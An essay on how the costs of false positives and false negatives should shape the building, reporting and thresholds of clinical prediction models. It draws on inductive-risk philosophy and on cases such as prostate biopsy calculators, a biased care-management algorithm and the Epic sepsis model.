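# Weighing the consequences of error in clinical prediction models and telling clinicians how confident a model is

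## The principle, the terms and a working example

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, or will develop one, from facts such as age, symptoms and test results. British general practitioners use one called QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which helps them decide whether to prescribe a statin. Researchers publish thousands of these models every year, according to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025).

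Every clinical prediction model flags some patients who turn out to be healthy and misses some who turn out to be ill. These two mistakes do different amounts of harm to different people, so anyone who builds, tests or approves a model has to decide how much evidence is enough before others rely on it. Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

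### How much evidence is enough

The principle is that the evidence required for a claim should rise with the harm done if the claim is wrong. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, illustrated it with two examples from factory quality control. We would want a high degree of confirmation before accepting that a drug does not contain a toxic ingredient in lethal quantity, because a mistake could kill people. We would accept a good deal less for the claim that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective, since a mistake would only leave some customers with a faulty buckle.

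Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that routine statistics involves the same decision. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent significance level tolerates a one-in-twenty chance of announcing an effect where none exists, and the customary levels rest on convention rather than theory. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that their first detonation would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form. Philosophers still dispute whether scientists should decide how much evidence is enough or should report a probability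 and leave that decision to others, but on either view somebody has to make it.

Using a prediction model means accepting a claim about it, for instance that its predicted risks hold for a particular hospital's patients, even though the model is not itself a single hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan extends the principle to this step. One of the examples is a neural network that outperformed dermatologists at telling melanoma from healthy moles in photographs, but was accurate only on white skin because its training images were biased. The evidence for its accuracy on white patients did not support the same claim about anyone else, and a hospital that overlooked the difference would have exposed its other patients to harm.

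### What a model takes in and gives out

The facts that go into a model are its predictors. The models relevant here produce one number between 0 and 1, the predicted risk. Developers may build them with regression, a statistical method that gives each predictor a weight, or with machine learning methods whose inner workings are harder to follow.

A calculator for prostate cancer shows the simple case. Grießner, Luck and colleagues (2026), in *External Validation of MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Risk Calculators*, print the full formula of the Radtke calculator, which estimates the risk that a biopsy will find clinically significant cancer, meaning a tumour of grade group 2 or higher on a five-step scale. It needs a man's age, the volume of his prostate, the result of a rectal examination, his blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a protein that often rises with prostate cancer) and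 a radiologist's score from 1 to 5 for how suspicious his MRI scan looks:

log-odds = −4.572 + 0.550 × ln(PSA) − 0.020 × volume + 0.034 × age + 0.712 if the rectal examination is suspicious + a term for the MRI score

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The MRI term is 0, 0.299, 1.198, 1.841 and 3.094 for scores of 1 to 5. A man of 65 with a PSA of 7 ng/ml, a prostate of 45 ml, a normal rectal examination and an MRI score of 4 has log-odds of −0.35 and a risk of 0.41. If the radiologist had scored the same scan 3, his risk would have been 0.27.

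A risk of 0.41 describes a group, meaning that the formula predicts significant cancer in about 41 of every 100 men with the same five values. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that truly individual risks don't exist, because a patient belongs to endlessly many groups. If the developers add a predictor such as family history, the man joins a different group with a different rate.

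### Errors and the measures built on them

A model may predict a 41 per cent risk of disease, but the clinician must either do a biopsy or not. Using the model to guide that choice requires a decision threshold, the predicted risk at or above which the clinician acts. A false positive is a flagged patient who does not have the condition, and a false negative is an unflagged patient who does.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the standard measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The example uses data on 894 women and flags everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more.

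| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 414 of 578, or 72%. A clinician with a flagged patient wants the positive predictive value, because sensitivity and specificity apply to patients grouped by diagnosis, which the clinician doesn't yet know. But positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. Nearly half the women in this study had a malignant tumour. In a clinic where only one woman in five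 did, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 40%.

Discrimination and calibration are measured on the predicted risks, without a threshold. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the condition above those without it. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100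 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the predicted risk of even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for cancer surgery.

Grießner and colleagues found a milder discrepancy in Salzburg when they applied the Radtke calculator and a rival, the Alberts calculator, to the same 97 men. The AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.774 and 0.768. The mean predicted risk was 48% with the Radtke calculator and 18% with the Alberts, while biopsies found significant cancer in 35% of the men. These figures are rough because there were only 34 cancers, but chance in the choice of patients cannot explain the thirty-point gap between the calculators, since both were applied to the same men.

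### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with the best possible model, because similar patients can have different outcomes. Two men with identical values in that model would get the same prediction, yet one may have cancer and the other not, and the prediction would not be wrong for either of them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing what the best possible model is, and more or better data could reduce it.

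Epistemic uncertainty is easy to underrate. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk and applied each one to the same 100 women, then repeated this with larger training samples. When only the random draw of training patients varied, the middle 95% of the estimates for one woman spanned 0.22 on average with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. They then also varied choices that any research team has to make, such as the type of algorithm, the treatment of missing values, the definition of tumour size and the hospital that supplied the data. With these added, the average span was 0.39 even with 10,000 training patients. The average AUROC stayed at about 0.92 or 0.93 throughout, so a reader who saw only that figure could not have known how much the estimates for each woman varied.

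The training sets were artificially enlarged from data on 1,022 real patients, which is a reason not to rely on the second decimal place. The pattern does not seem limited to ovarian tumours, though. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) report that models for deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein) performed similarly but gave highly varying individual predictions.

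### Three meanings of "confidence"

A model's confidence may mean the predicted risk, as when a developer describes a risk of 0.97 as 97% confidence that cancer is present. It may mean the uncertainty about that risk, which statisticians usually express as a 95% interval around the estimate. Or it may mean trust in the model as a whole, which people judge by asking how the developers built it, who has tested it and on which patients.

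Riley and colleagues give the example of a 40-year-old man for whom a model estimates a prostate cancer risk of 0.005, or one in 200, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.10. The predicted risk alone looks reassuring, but the interval extends to one in ten, and they suggest that a man of this age might want more information before deciding against a biopsy.

With far more data, the developers might have narrowed the interval to between 0.004 and 0.006. The man would still have little reason to rely on it if they had recruited only men over 55, or had counted every man who never had a biopsy as free of cancer. The usual kind of interval reflects only the random draw of training patients, so a badly conceived model with an enormous data set will produce very narrow intervals. A thoroughly tested model might estimate the same man's risk at 0.50 after a worrying scan, with an interval from 0.49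 to 0.51. The estimate would be precise and he would have good reason to trust the model, but nobody could tell him whether he had cancer.

"Model confidence" is best kept for a model's own indication of how likely it is to be right in a given case. Trust has to rest on grounds outside the model's output, and those grounds are often poor. Riley and colleagues cite a review that judged 545 of 606 prognostic models for Covid-19 to be at high risk of bias. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting a tool. They include whether the developers studied patients like the clinician's own, how they defined the outcome, and who bears the consequences when the model is wrong.

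### A biopsy clinic

A hypothetical clinic sees 1,000 men with suspected prostate cancer, of whom 200 have cancer and 800 do not. "Cancer" here means clinically significant cancer, which excludes slow-growing tumours that may never cause problems. A model estimates each man's risk of cancer from the same five predictors as the Radtke calculator. The clinic offers a biopsy to men whose risk is high enough and sends the rest home.

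The clinic is invented, but one in five is a plausible share for men not yet selected for biopsy. In the European trial of PSA screening, 24% of biopsies after a positive test found prostate cancer, according to The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening*. The Salzburg figure was 35%, among men whose doctors had already used MRI scans to help decide on a biopsy.

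Any of the 800 men in this clinic who gets a false positive has a biopsy he did not need. A clinician takes a dozen or more samples with a needle, either through the wall of the rectum or through the skin in front of it. Bryant, Marian and colleagues (2025), in *Local anaesthetic transperineal biopsy versus transrectal prostate biopsy in prostate cancer detection*, compared the two routes in 1,126 British men. Nine of the 564 men assigned to the rectal route were admitted to hospital with an infection, against two of the 562 assigned to the route through the skin. Serious adverse events occurred in 4% of the rectal group and 2% of the other. However, 38% of men found the route through the skin immediately painful and embarrassing, against 27% for the rectal route. Latcu, Petrica and colleagues (2026), in *Transperineal Versus Transrectal Prostate Biopsy in the MRI-Targeted Era*, also describe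 bleeding and a modest loss of erectile function that recovers within about three months. They add that a biopsy may find an insignificant tumour, which then leads to surveillance or treatment that the man would have been better off without.

A false negative means that one of the 200 men goes home with undiagnosed cancer. The cancer may grow until symptoms or a later test reveal it, and treatment may be less effective by then. Evidence on the size of that harm is indirect. Roobol, de Vos and colleagues (2025), in *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*, followed 162,236 men for a median of 23 years and found prostate cancer mortality 13% lower among those offered PSA tests. Screening averted one death for every 12 men diagnosed and raised the number of diagnoses by 30%. The trial compared offering tests with not offering them, and didn't directly compare found cancers with missed ones.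 Still, it suggests that a missed cancer is often survivable and sometimes fatal, with the deaths coming many years later. The harm is probably greater for the 200 men in the clinic, because the trial's diagnoses also included harmless tumours.

The clinic will also learn of a false positive much sooner than a false negative, because the pathologist's report comes soon after the biopsy. Nobody takes a sample from the man who went home, so his case looks like a success unless he comes back.

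In medicine a missed case is typically the worse error, as Van Calster and colleagues observe. By Rudner's principle, the claim that a man can safely go home then needs stronger evidence than the claim that he should have a biopsy. How much stronger depends on how much worse a missed case is than an unnecessary biopsy, and any score that combines the two errors, such as net benefit, needs a figure for that difference. The figure varies from man to man. Riley and colleagues compare their 40-year-old with a man of 85 who has several other illnesses. The older man might see the same risk interval, reaching up to one in ten, and reasonably decide against a biopsy. He has less to gain from finding a tumour early, and the biopsy is no less harmful for him.

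## Deciding who should weigh the errors

Each of the two errors harms some men more than others, so somebody has to decide whose view of those harms a model should reflect. The developer can build one weighting into the software, the hospital can set a policy, or the clinician can work it out with each patient. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s over a closely related question, whether scientists should weigh errors themselves.

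### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner wanted to show that even a perfect scientist has to make value judgments. His argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* has three premises: accepting or rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, no evidence is ever conclusive, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Earlier writers had argued instead that science involves values because scientists choose which problems to study and have ordinary human preferences. Critics replied that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that a good scientist tries to keep preferences out.

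The argument's weak point is its first premise. The second is hard to deny, and the third is plausible for any claim that people will act on.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. They should report a probability and let each user combine it with his own stakes. In his example, a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. The evidence might be good enough to justify injecting pet monkeys but not children. The scientist cannot tell from the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" who will get the injection, so a single decision to accept or reject it will serve either the physician or the vet badly. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve the problem, because that standard is too strict for the monkeys.

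The expected harm of a choice is the probability that it is a mistake multiplied by how bad the patient thinks that mistake would be. Suppose a man's risk of cancer is 0.15 and he thinks a missed cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Counted in unnecessary biopsies, the expected harm is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 if he goes home and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 if he has the biopsy, so he should have it. Another man with the same risk thinks a missed cancer is only three times as bad. His expected harm is 0.45 if he goes home and 0.85 if he has the biopsy, so he should go home. Giving both men the same verdict of "cancer" or "no cancer" would suit only one of them.

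Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.15 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.15, and so has had to decide that the evidence for that figure was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's job than accepting any others. He considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his own view. Another was that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability. Jeffrey admitted that these difficulties might defeat his account, but he held that they could not make Rudner's tenable.

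Jeffrey's answer is fair for a person's private beliefs. Someone who would bet on the ice at four to one has a degree of belief without needing to have accepted any hypothesis about what that degree is. But the developers of a published prediction model have to commit to one formula. Barreñada and colleagues found that reasonable differences in how a team builds a model could change one woman's estimated risk a lot, so deciding that an estimate is good enough to publish can be a serious decision. Rudner's rejoinder is therefore a strong objection here, but it doesn't show that the people who publish the risk should also decide who has a biopsy.

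### Choices made before any conclusion

Jeffrey's division of labour assumes that a scientist can arrive at the probability without weighing any errors. Heather Douglas (2000) disputed this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Carl Hempel, the philosopher who coined the term "inductive risk", had applied it to the decision to accept or reject a hypothesis. Douglas extended it to earlier choices, such as which method to use, how to classify the data and which background assumptions to use when interpreting them. A mistake in any of these choices can harm other people.

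Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours. Pathologists read the same slides of the female rats' livers three times. At the middle dose, they found tumours in 20 of 50 rats in the first reading, 27 in a second reading for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and 9 in a third reading requested by the paper industry in 1990. The seven pathologists who did the third reading could not readily agree on how to classify what they saw, so they decided by majority vote.

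A pathologist who treats every borderline slide as free of cancer will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, and regulators may then allow too much of it. Treating them all as cancerous will tend to make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry will pay for unnecessary controls. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, because any bias would then affect all the groups alike. It couldn't fully work here because livers from the two higher doses, which supplied most of the borderline slides, showed signs of acute poisoning that a pathologist would recognise.

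Douglas distinguishes direct from indirect roles for values, so that scientists are not free to find whatever they would like. Values play a direct role when they count for or against an action in itself, as when researchers refuse to experiment on people without their consent. They play an indirect role when they help to settle how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of a mistake. A direct role is legitimate in choosing what to study, ruling out unethical methods and deciding how to use the results, but only an indirect role is legitimate in judging what the evidence shows. On this view, a pathologist may call a doubtful prostate sample cancerous because missing a cancer would be worse than a false alarm, but not because the hospital earns money from surgery.

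She allows two exceptions to her argument. Scientists needn't consider the consequences of error when the chance of error is negligible, or when a mistake would affect nobody outside the field, which she thinks is true of research on the coherence of atom beams. Clinical prediction models clearly fit neither exception.

This seems the strongest part of the case against Jeffrey. A regulator who receives a tumour count cannot weigh the borderline slides, because the count does not show which slides were borderline. Similarly, a clinician who receives a risk estimate from a model cannot weigh the doubtful diagnoses in its training data. But the argument also creates a danger that Douglas doesn't discuss. If the pathologists lean towards diagnosing cancer to be safe, and the clinic then sets a low threshold to be safe, patients get the same precaution twice without anyone having decided that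 they should. So a developer who cannot avoid leaning one way should at least tell the people who will set the threshold about it.

### Hedged claims and reporting scales

Gregor Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, thinks scientists can avoid most of these judgments by being careful about what they claim. He reconstructs the opposing argument from three premises: to be useful to policy makers, scientists must accept or reject plain hypotheses under uncertainty; doing so requires them to choose which chances of error to tolerate; and neither logic nor the evidence settles that choice. Betz grants that the argument is strong if the first premise is true, but he rejects that premise. He thinks scientists can instead report the range of results under different readings of the slides, different models or different significance levels, or make conditional claims such as "if these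 error rates are acceptable, then we find the following".

Betz's motive is relevant to medicine. He wants elected bodies to set public goals and individuals to make their own private choices, and he worries that experts will take over both if their findings contain moral assumptions. He cites, as a working example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) guidance for its authors, which lists six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each.

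Douglas answers this in a later book, which Betz quotes. She argues that anyone who states an uncertainty has judged the statement accurate enough, and that this judgment also depends on what would follow from a mistake. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as "coal burns" or "plutonium is toxic". Such claims could in principle be wrong, but no sensible decision maker worries that they are.

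Betz is right that some hedged claims are that secure. "We tested this model only on men over 55" is a useful example. But a clinician gets hardly any help from learning that a patient's risk is somewhere between 1% and 60%, however safe that statement is. Developers have to stop weakening their claims at some point, and the right point depends partly on what the clinician will do with the result. They can also hedge only against doubts that have occurred to them. A team that had not noticed the lack of dark skin in its melanoma photographs would have published a careful interval and still misled people. Betz accepts that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty, and he treats freedom from values as an ideal to approach. That ideal is reasonable, but someone still has to make the judgments that remain.

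Katie Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists also make value judgments when they report their beliefs. She generalises Rudner's first premise, so that scientists need not accept or reject anything but must express their beliefs in a form their audience can use. Often that form is a scale with a few fixed steps, and an adviser whose belief lies between "likely" and "very likely" must choose one of them. The choice may overstate or understate the danger, and which mistake is worse depends on its consequences. Steele also tries to complete Rudner's rejoinder to Jeffrey by distinguishing private from public decisions. That seems the right approach, since a published figure can do harm in a way that a private belief cannot.

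Steele's argument matters more for a model the coarser its scale is. If the software prints a risk of 0.41, rounding has removed almost no information. If it prints "low", "medium" or "high", the developer must decide where each band ends, and a man just below a boundary gets a more reassuring answer than a man just above it.

Philosophers have not settled the wider dispute. Hatchwell offers a new defence of Jeffrey in *Individual values and inductive risk*, while Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that scientific enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Dressel takes a position between these in *Inductive risk* (2022), arguing that an idealised scientist who reasons perfectly with probabilities would not have to make the kind of value judgments that threaten value-free science, but in some cases should make them.

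For clinical prediction models, Jeffrey is arguably right about the final decision and Douglas about the steps before it. Developers can leave the biopsy decision to other people, so Rudner's first premise fails there. But they have to make some choices about data and definitions themselves, or the model would never get built. Those choices require weighing the consequences of error, as Rudner described, and users need to know how the developers weighed them.

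### A risk or a verdict

Two versions of the software in the biopsy clinic could use the same formula but report the result differently. One displays the predicted risk. The other compares that risk with a threshold of, say, 10% and displays only "positive" or "negative", the coarsest possible reporting scale. Whoever chose the threshold has decided the relative harm of the two errors for every man who comes in.

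Showing only a positive or negative result also discards information, because men with risks of 1% and 9% both get "negative". Someone who thinks a missed cancer is twenty times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy would want the biopsy at 9% but not at 1%, by the same multiplication as before. Neither he nor his clinician can act on that preference, because they can't tell which risk he has. The first version, which displays the risk, leaves the decision open with almost no drawback, since they can still apply a 10% threshold if they want one. However, the risk itself is still not free of value judgments.

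*Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the built-in threshold as the status quo in AI diagnosis. Programmers often set the threshold, and the doctor gets a recommendation without knowing the threshold or the probability.

### Patients who differ over the two errors

The commentary *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (Birch, Creel, Jha and Plutynski, 2022) argues against having a programmer choose one decision threshold for all patients. It uses the example of breast cancer screening, where a program estimates the probability of cancer from a mammogram and somebody must decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, typically a biopsy. Lowering the threshold for recall can produce more false positives, and raising it more missed cancers. Women differ over which they fear more, so a single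 threshold will impose one set of values on all of them.

Birch and colleagues compare six ways of organising the decision and recommend work on two. In one, the clinician receives the probability and a profile of the patient's attitudes to risk, and makes a recommendation that fits both. In the other, the software combines the probability with the profile, and the clinician may overrule it. They doubt the other four, which ignore the patient's values, leave out the clinician, or both. One of these gives the clinician the raw probability but no information about what the patient wants. They think displaying the risk is not enough, because a clinician who never asks what the patient wants will apply their own threshold.

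The profile would come from a questionnaire like those financial advisers use to find out how much risk an investor will accept. A patient might say how strongly she agrees with the statement "I would rather risk surgical complications from treating a benign tumour than risk missing a cancerous one."

Their evidence about patients is suggestive but fairly thin. They surveyed patient-advocacy groups in the United States and found that most respondents accepted some use of AI if a human also read the image. Most worried that a person or a program might hide the uncertainty from them or manage it without considering their preferences. Members of advocacy groups have probably thought about these issues more than most patients. A survey also can't show that tailored thresholds lead to decisions patients are happier with afterwards, only that people object to having their values ignored. The argument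 rests mainly on respect for autonomy, so it would hold even if survey results were disappointing.

The practical difficulties may be more serious, and Birch and colleagues list several. The wording of a question can change a patient's answer. Many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis (finding a disease that would never have harmed them), so they cannot weigh it against a missed cancer. Clinicians may be unwilling or unprepared to use the profile. Some patients have no preference or don't want to state one, so they still need a sensible default threshold. This is a large concession because, if many patients rely on the default, whoever sets it will decide how to weigh the errors for them.

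Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, add that the patient is seldom the only person with a stake. They imagine a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no clear hormone deficiency, and whose doctor must decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. The boy might think two extra centimetres are worth two years of daily injections. The doctor might give more weight to the rare side effects, and the insurer and the drug company may each take a different view. Yu and colleagues regard the preferences of competing parties as fundamentally incompatible, so averaging them doesn't settle whose preferences should count. Because asking each patient takes time, researchers often use surveys of the general population instead. A population average may not match what a particular patient wants, and Birch and colleagues raise the same objection to a fixed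 threshold.

### Screening, emergencies and shared standards

Individual thresholds are easiest to justify for patients like the man in the biopsy clinic, who has time to talk and will bear most of the harm himself. The argument for them needs testing in cases where there is no time to talk or much of the harm would fall on other people.

Screening programmes deal with large numbers of people, most of them healthy, and the patient is usually not in the room when somebody reads the image, but a programme could send the questionnaire with the invitation. Capacity is a harder problem. If a clinic can do 300 biopsies a year and enough anxious men choose a very low threshold, men at higher risk will wait longer. Respect for a man's autonomy doesn't entitle him to other people's places in the queue, so a programme can reasonably set a default and limit how far individuals may move it. But it has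 no comparable reason to stop a man from declining a biopsy that the default would offer him, because declining doesn't harm anyone else.

In an emergency, the patient may be unconscious and unable to answer a questionnaire. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must still either sound or stay silent, so it needs a default threshold chosen before the patient arrives. That is no reason to leave the choice to the software company, since a hospital's own emergency staff can set the default in advance and know how many alarms they can answer. If the patient has left instructions, or a relative knows what the patient would want, the clinician can still depart from the default when deciding on treatment.

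The most difficult cases are those that need a uniform standard. Yu and colleagues discuss the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function that doctors calculate from a blood test and that helps determine who is eligible for a kidney transplant. Donated kidneys are scarce, so if patients could choose their own thresholds, the most determined would gain at the expense of others who were just as ill. Everyone on the waiting list needs the same rule, and an accountable public body should set it.

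The history of eGFR also supports Douglas, because both the formula and the cut-off involved value judgments. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment had made the formula more accurate, but from 2020 major hospitals challenged it, partly because it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance accuracy and fairness. Letting each clinician choose the threshold would not have solved the problem with the formula.

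The argument for a uniform way of estimating risk is much stronger than the argument for a uniform threshold. In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, John argues that the argument from inductive risk does not apply to public communication, and that there are ethical reasons for keeping value judgments about the consequences of error out of it. A developer who sells one model to many hospitals is in much the same position as someone addressing the public, because the users' values vary and are mostly unknown. If each developer raised its risk estimates a little to be cautious, a reported 10% would mean something different in every product, and neither doctors nor patients could apply their own values to it.

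### Who should set the threshold

A threshold fixed by the developer is simple to use. It also lets a regulator test the product and know what it is approving, because sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, and ethical arguments tend to neglect this advantage. The developer may have more data than any single hospital. But it doesn't know how many biopsies a clinic can do or what its patients fear, and it may have a commercial interest in where the threshold is set. These are reasons for developers to publish performance at several thresholds and to keep the predicted risk visible. They might recommend a starting threshold, provided they explain the relative weight it assumes for false positives and false negatives.

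Hospitals are better placed to choose the default. They know their patients and their capacity, and they can consult patient groups, write down their reasons and change the default if it works badly. But they also pay for biopsies and answer for missed cancers, so they may choose a default that protects their budget or reputation. Publishing their reasons makes this easier to notice. When hospitals share a scarce resource, such as donor kidneys, a national body should choose the default.

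Clinicians should be free to depart from the default because they can add knowledge of the individual patient, including facts the model never received. But if each clinician simply picks a threshold, two men with the same risk and the same wishes may get different advice because one doctor is more afraid of missing a cancer than the other. The doctor's values would then replace the programmer's, and patients would be no better off.

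Patients have the strongest claim to weigh the errors when they would bear most of the harm, such as an infection or an undiagnosed tumour. They don't need to name a percentage, because the clinician can ask how they feel about the two mistakes and work out what that implies at their level of risk. In the biopsy clinic, the software shows each man's risk, and the clinician first makes the offer set by the hospital's default. The man can decline it or ask for a biopsy he would not get under the default. The clinic can refuse that request if it would delay a biopsy for someone at higher risk, but it should tell him why.

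## Finding the design choices whose errors would cost most

Before a clinic chooses a threshold, the model's developers have already decided what the model predicts, which patients' data to train it on and which facts to include. Nobody can see these choices in the predicted risk, but a mistake in any of them can lead the clinic to send men with cancer home, however carefully it sets the threshold.

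In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) examines such design choices in machine learning, using the example of software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Biddle argues that these systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because designing them involves trade-offs that reflect values. Many of the choices have distant effects on people's lives, and some affect one group more than another.

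Building a medical model involves similar trade-offs at almost every step, and each choice affects which patients are worse off. Billing records cover millions of patients but are often wrong about who was ill, while a panel of doctors reading case notes is more accurate but can only cover a few hundred. Leaving out patients with incomplete records makes the data cleaner, but it may also exclude those who find it hardest to get tests.

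### The question and the outcome label

A clinician usually wants to know who will benefit from an action, whereas a prediction model estimates who has a condition or will develop it. A patient at high risk may not benefit much, like the 85-year-old man who has less to gain from finding a tumour early. If developers predict risk when the decision depends on benefit, some patients get an intervention that can't help them, and others who needed it may go without. Testing the model's accuracy won't reveal this error, because the test only measures how well the model predicts risk.

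Developers also need an outcome label, the entry in past patients' records that represents the outcome. A poor label harms the patients whose illness it undercounts. The error is hard to detect because the test data normally use the same label as the training data.

A well-known example comes from American care-management programmes, which give people with complex health needs extra attention from nurses and additional appointments. Health systems use commercial software to choose the patients, assuming that those with the greatest needs will benefit most. The software's developers used the next year's medical spending to represent need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients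 in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. A count of conditions is a crude measure of need, but tests for diabetes, blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia also indicated greater need among Black patients. The software did not use race as a predictor. The difference arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination all reduce the care that Black patients receive.

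The model was far from fair when judged on health, though it looked fair when judged on spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction for the difference in health by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

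They also trained three new models that differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. However, the group selected by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the group selected by the chronic-condition model. A health system that mainly wanted to save money could have defended the cost label, which most of the industry used.

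Doctors did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with the same scores, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers later worked with the manufacturer to test a version that predicted a combination of future costs and flare-ups of chronic conditions.

### The patients and the predictors

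A model learns from the patients in its training data, so a narrow sample poses the greatest risk to the patients it leaves out, like those with darker skin in the melanoma example. More computation doesn't help because training can only reduce errors on the data the developers supply, as Karaca (2021) points out in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*. Comparing the training patients with the patients the model is intended for, or testing the model separately on each group, reveals the error.

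Predictors cause a different problem when they reflect what clinicians already suspect. For example, a doctor may order a blood culture because she thinks a patient may have an infection. A model that uses the order as a predictor can perform well on old records without giving her new information, and it will perform worst for patients whose illness nobody has noticed.

The Epic Sepsis Model had this weakness as well as a doubtful label. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scored each inpatient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and its predictors included antibiotics. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering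 antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the model, objected that the model had therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians recognised and when they recognised them.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) applied Epic's sepsis model to 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, using a clinical definition of sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and still raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. It flagged only 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics.

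Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives, as Healthcare Innovation reported in *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. This is true, but a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed, and it would not have changed the AUROC. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies of the model and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65, so Michigan's result was not an exception.

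A later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), scored the same model in three ways on 77,582 hospital stays. It shows how much a model's score depends on the period in which predictions are counted.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
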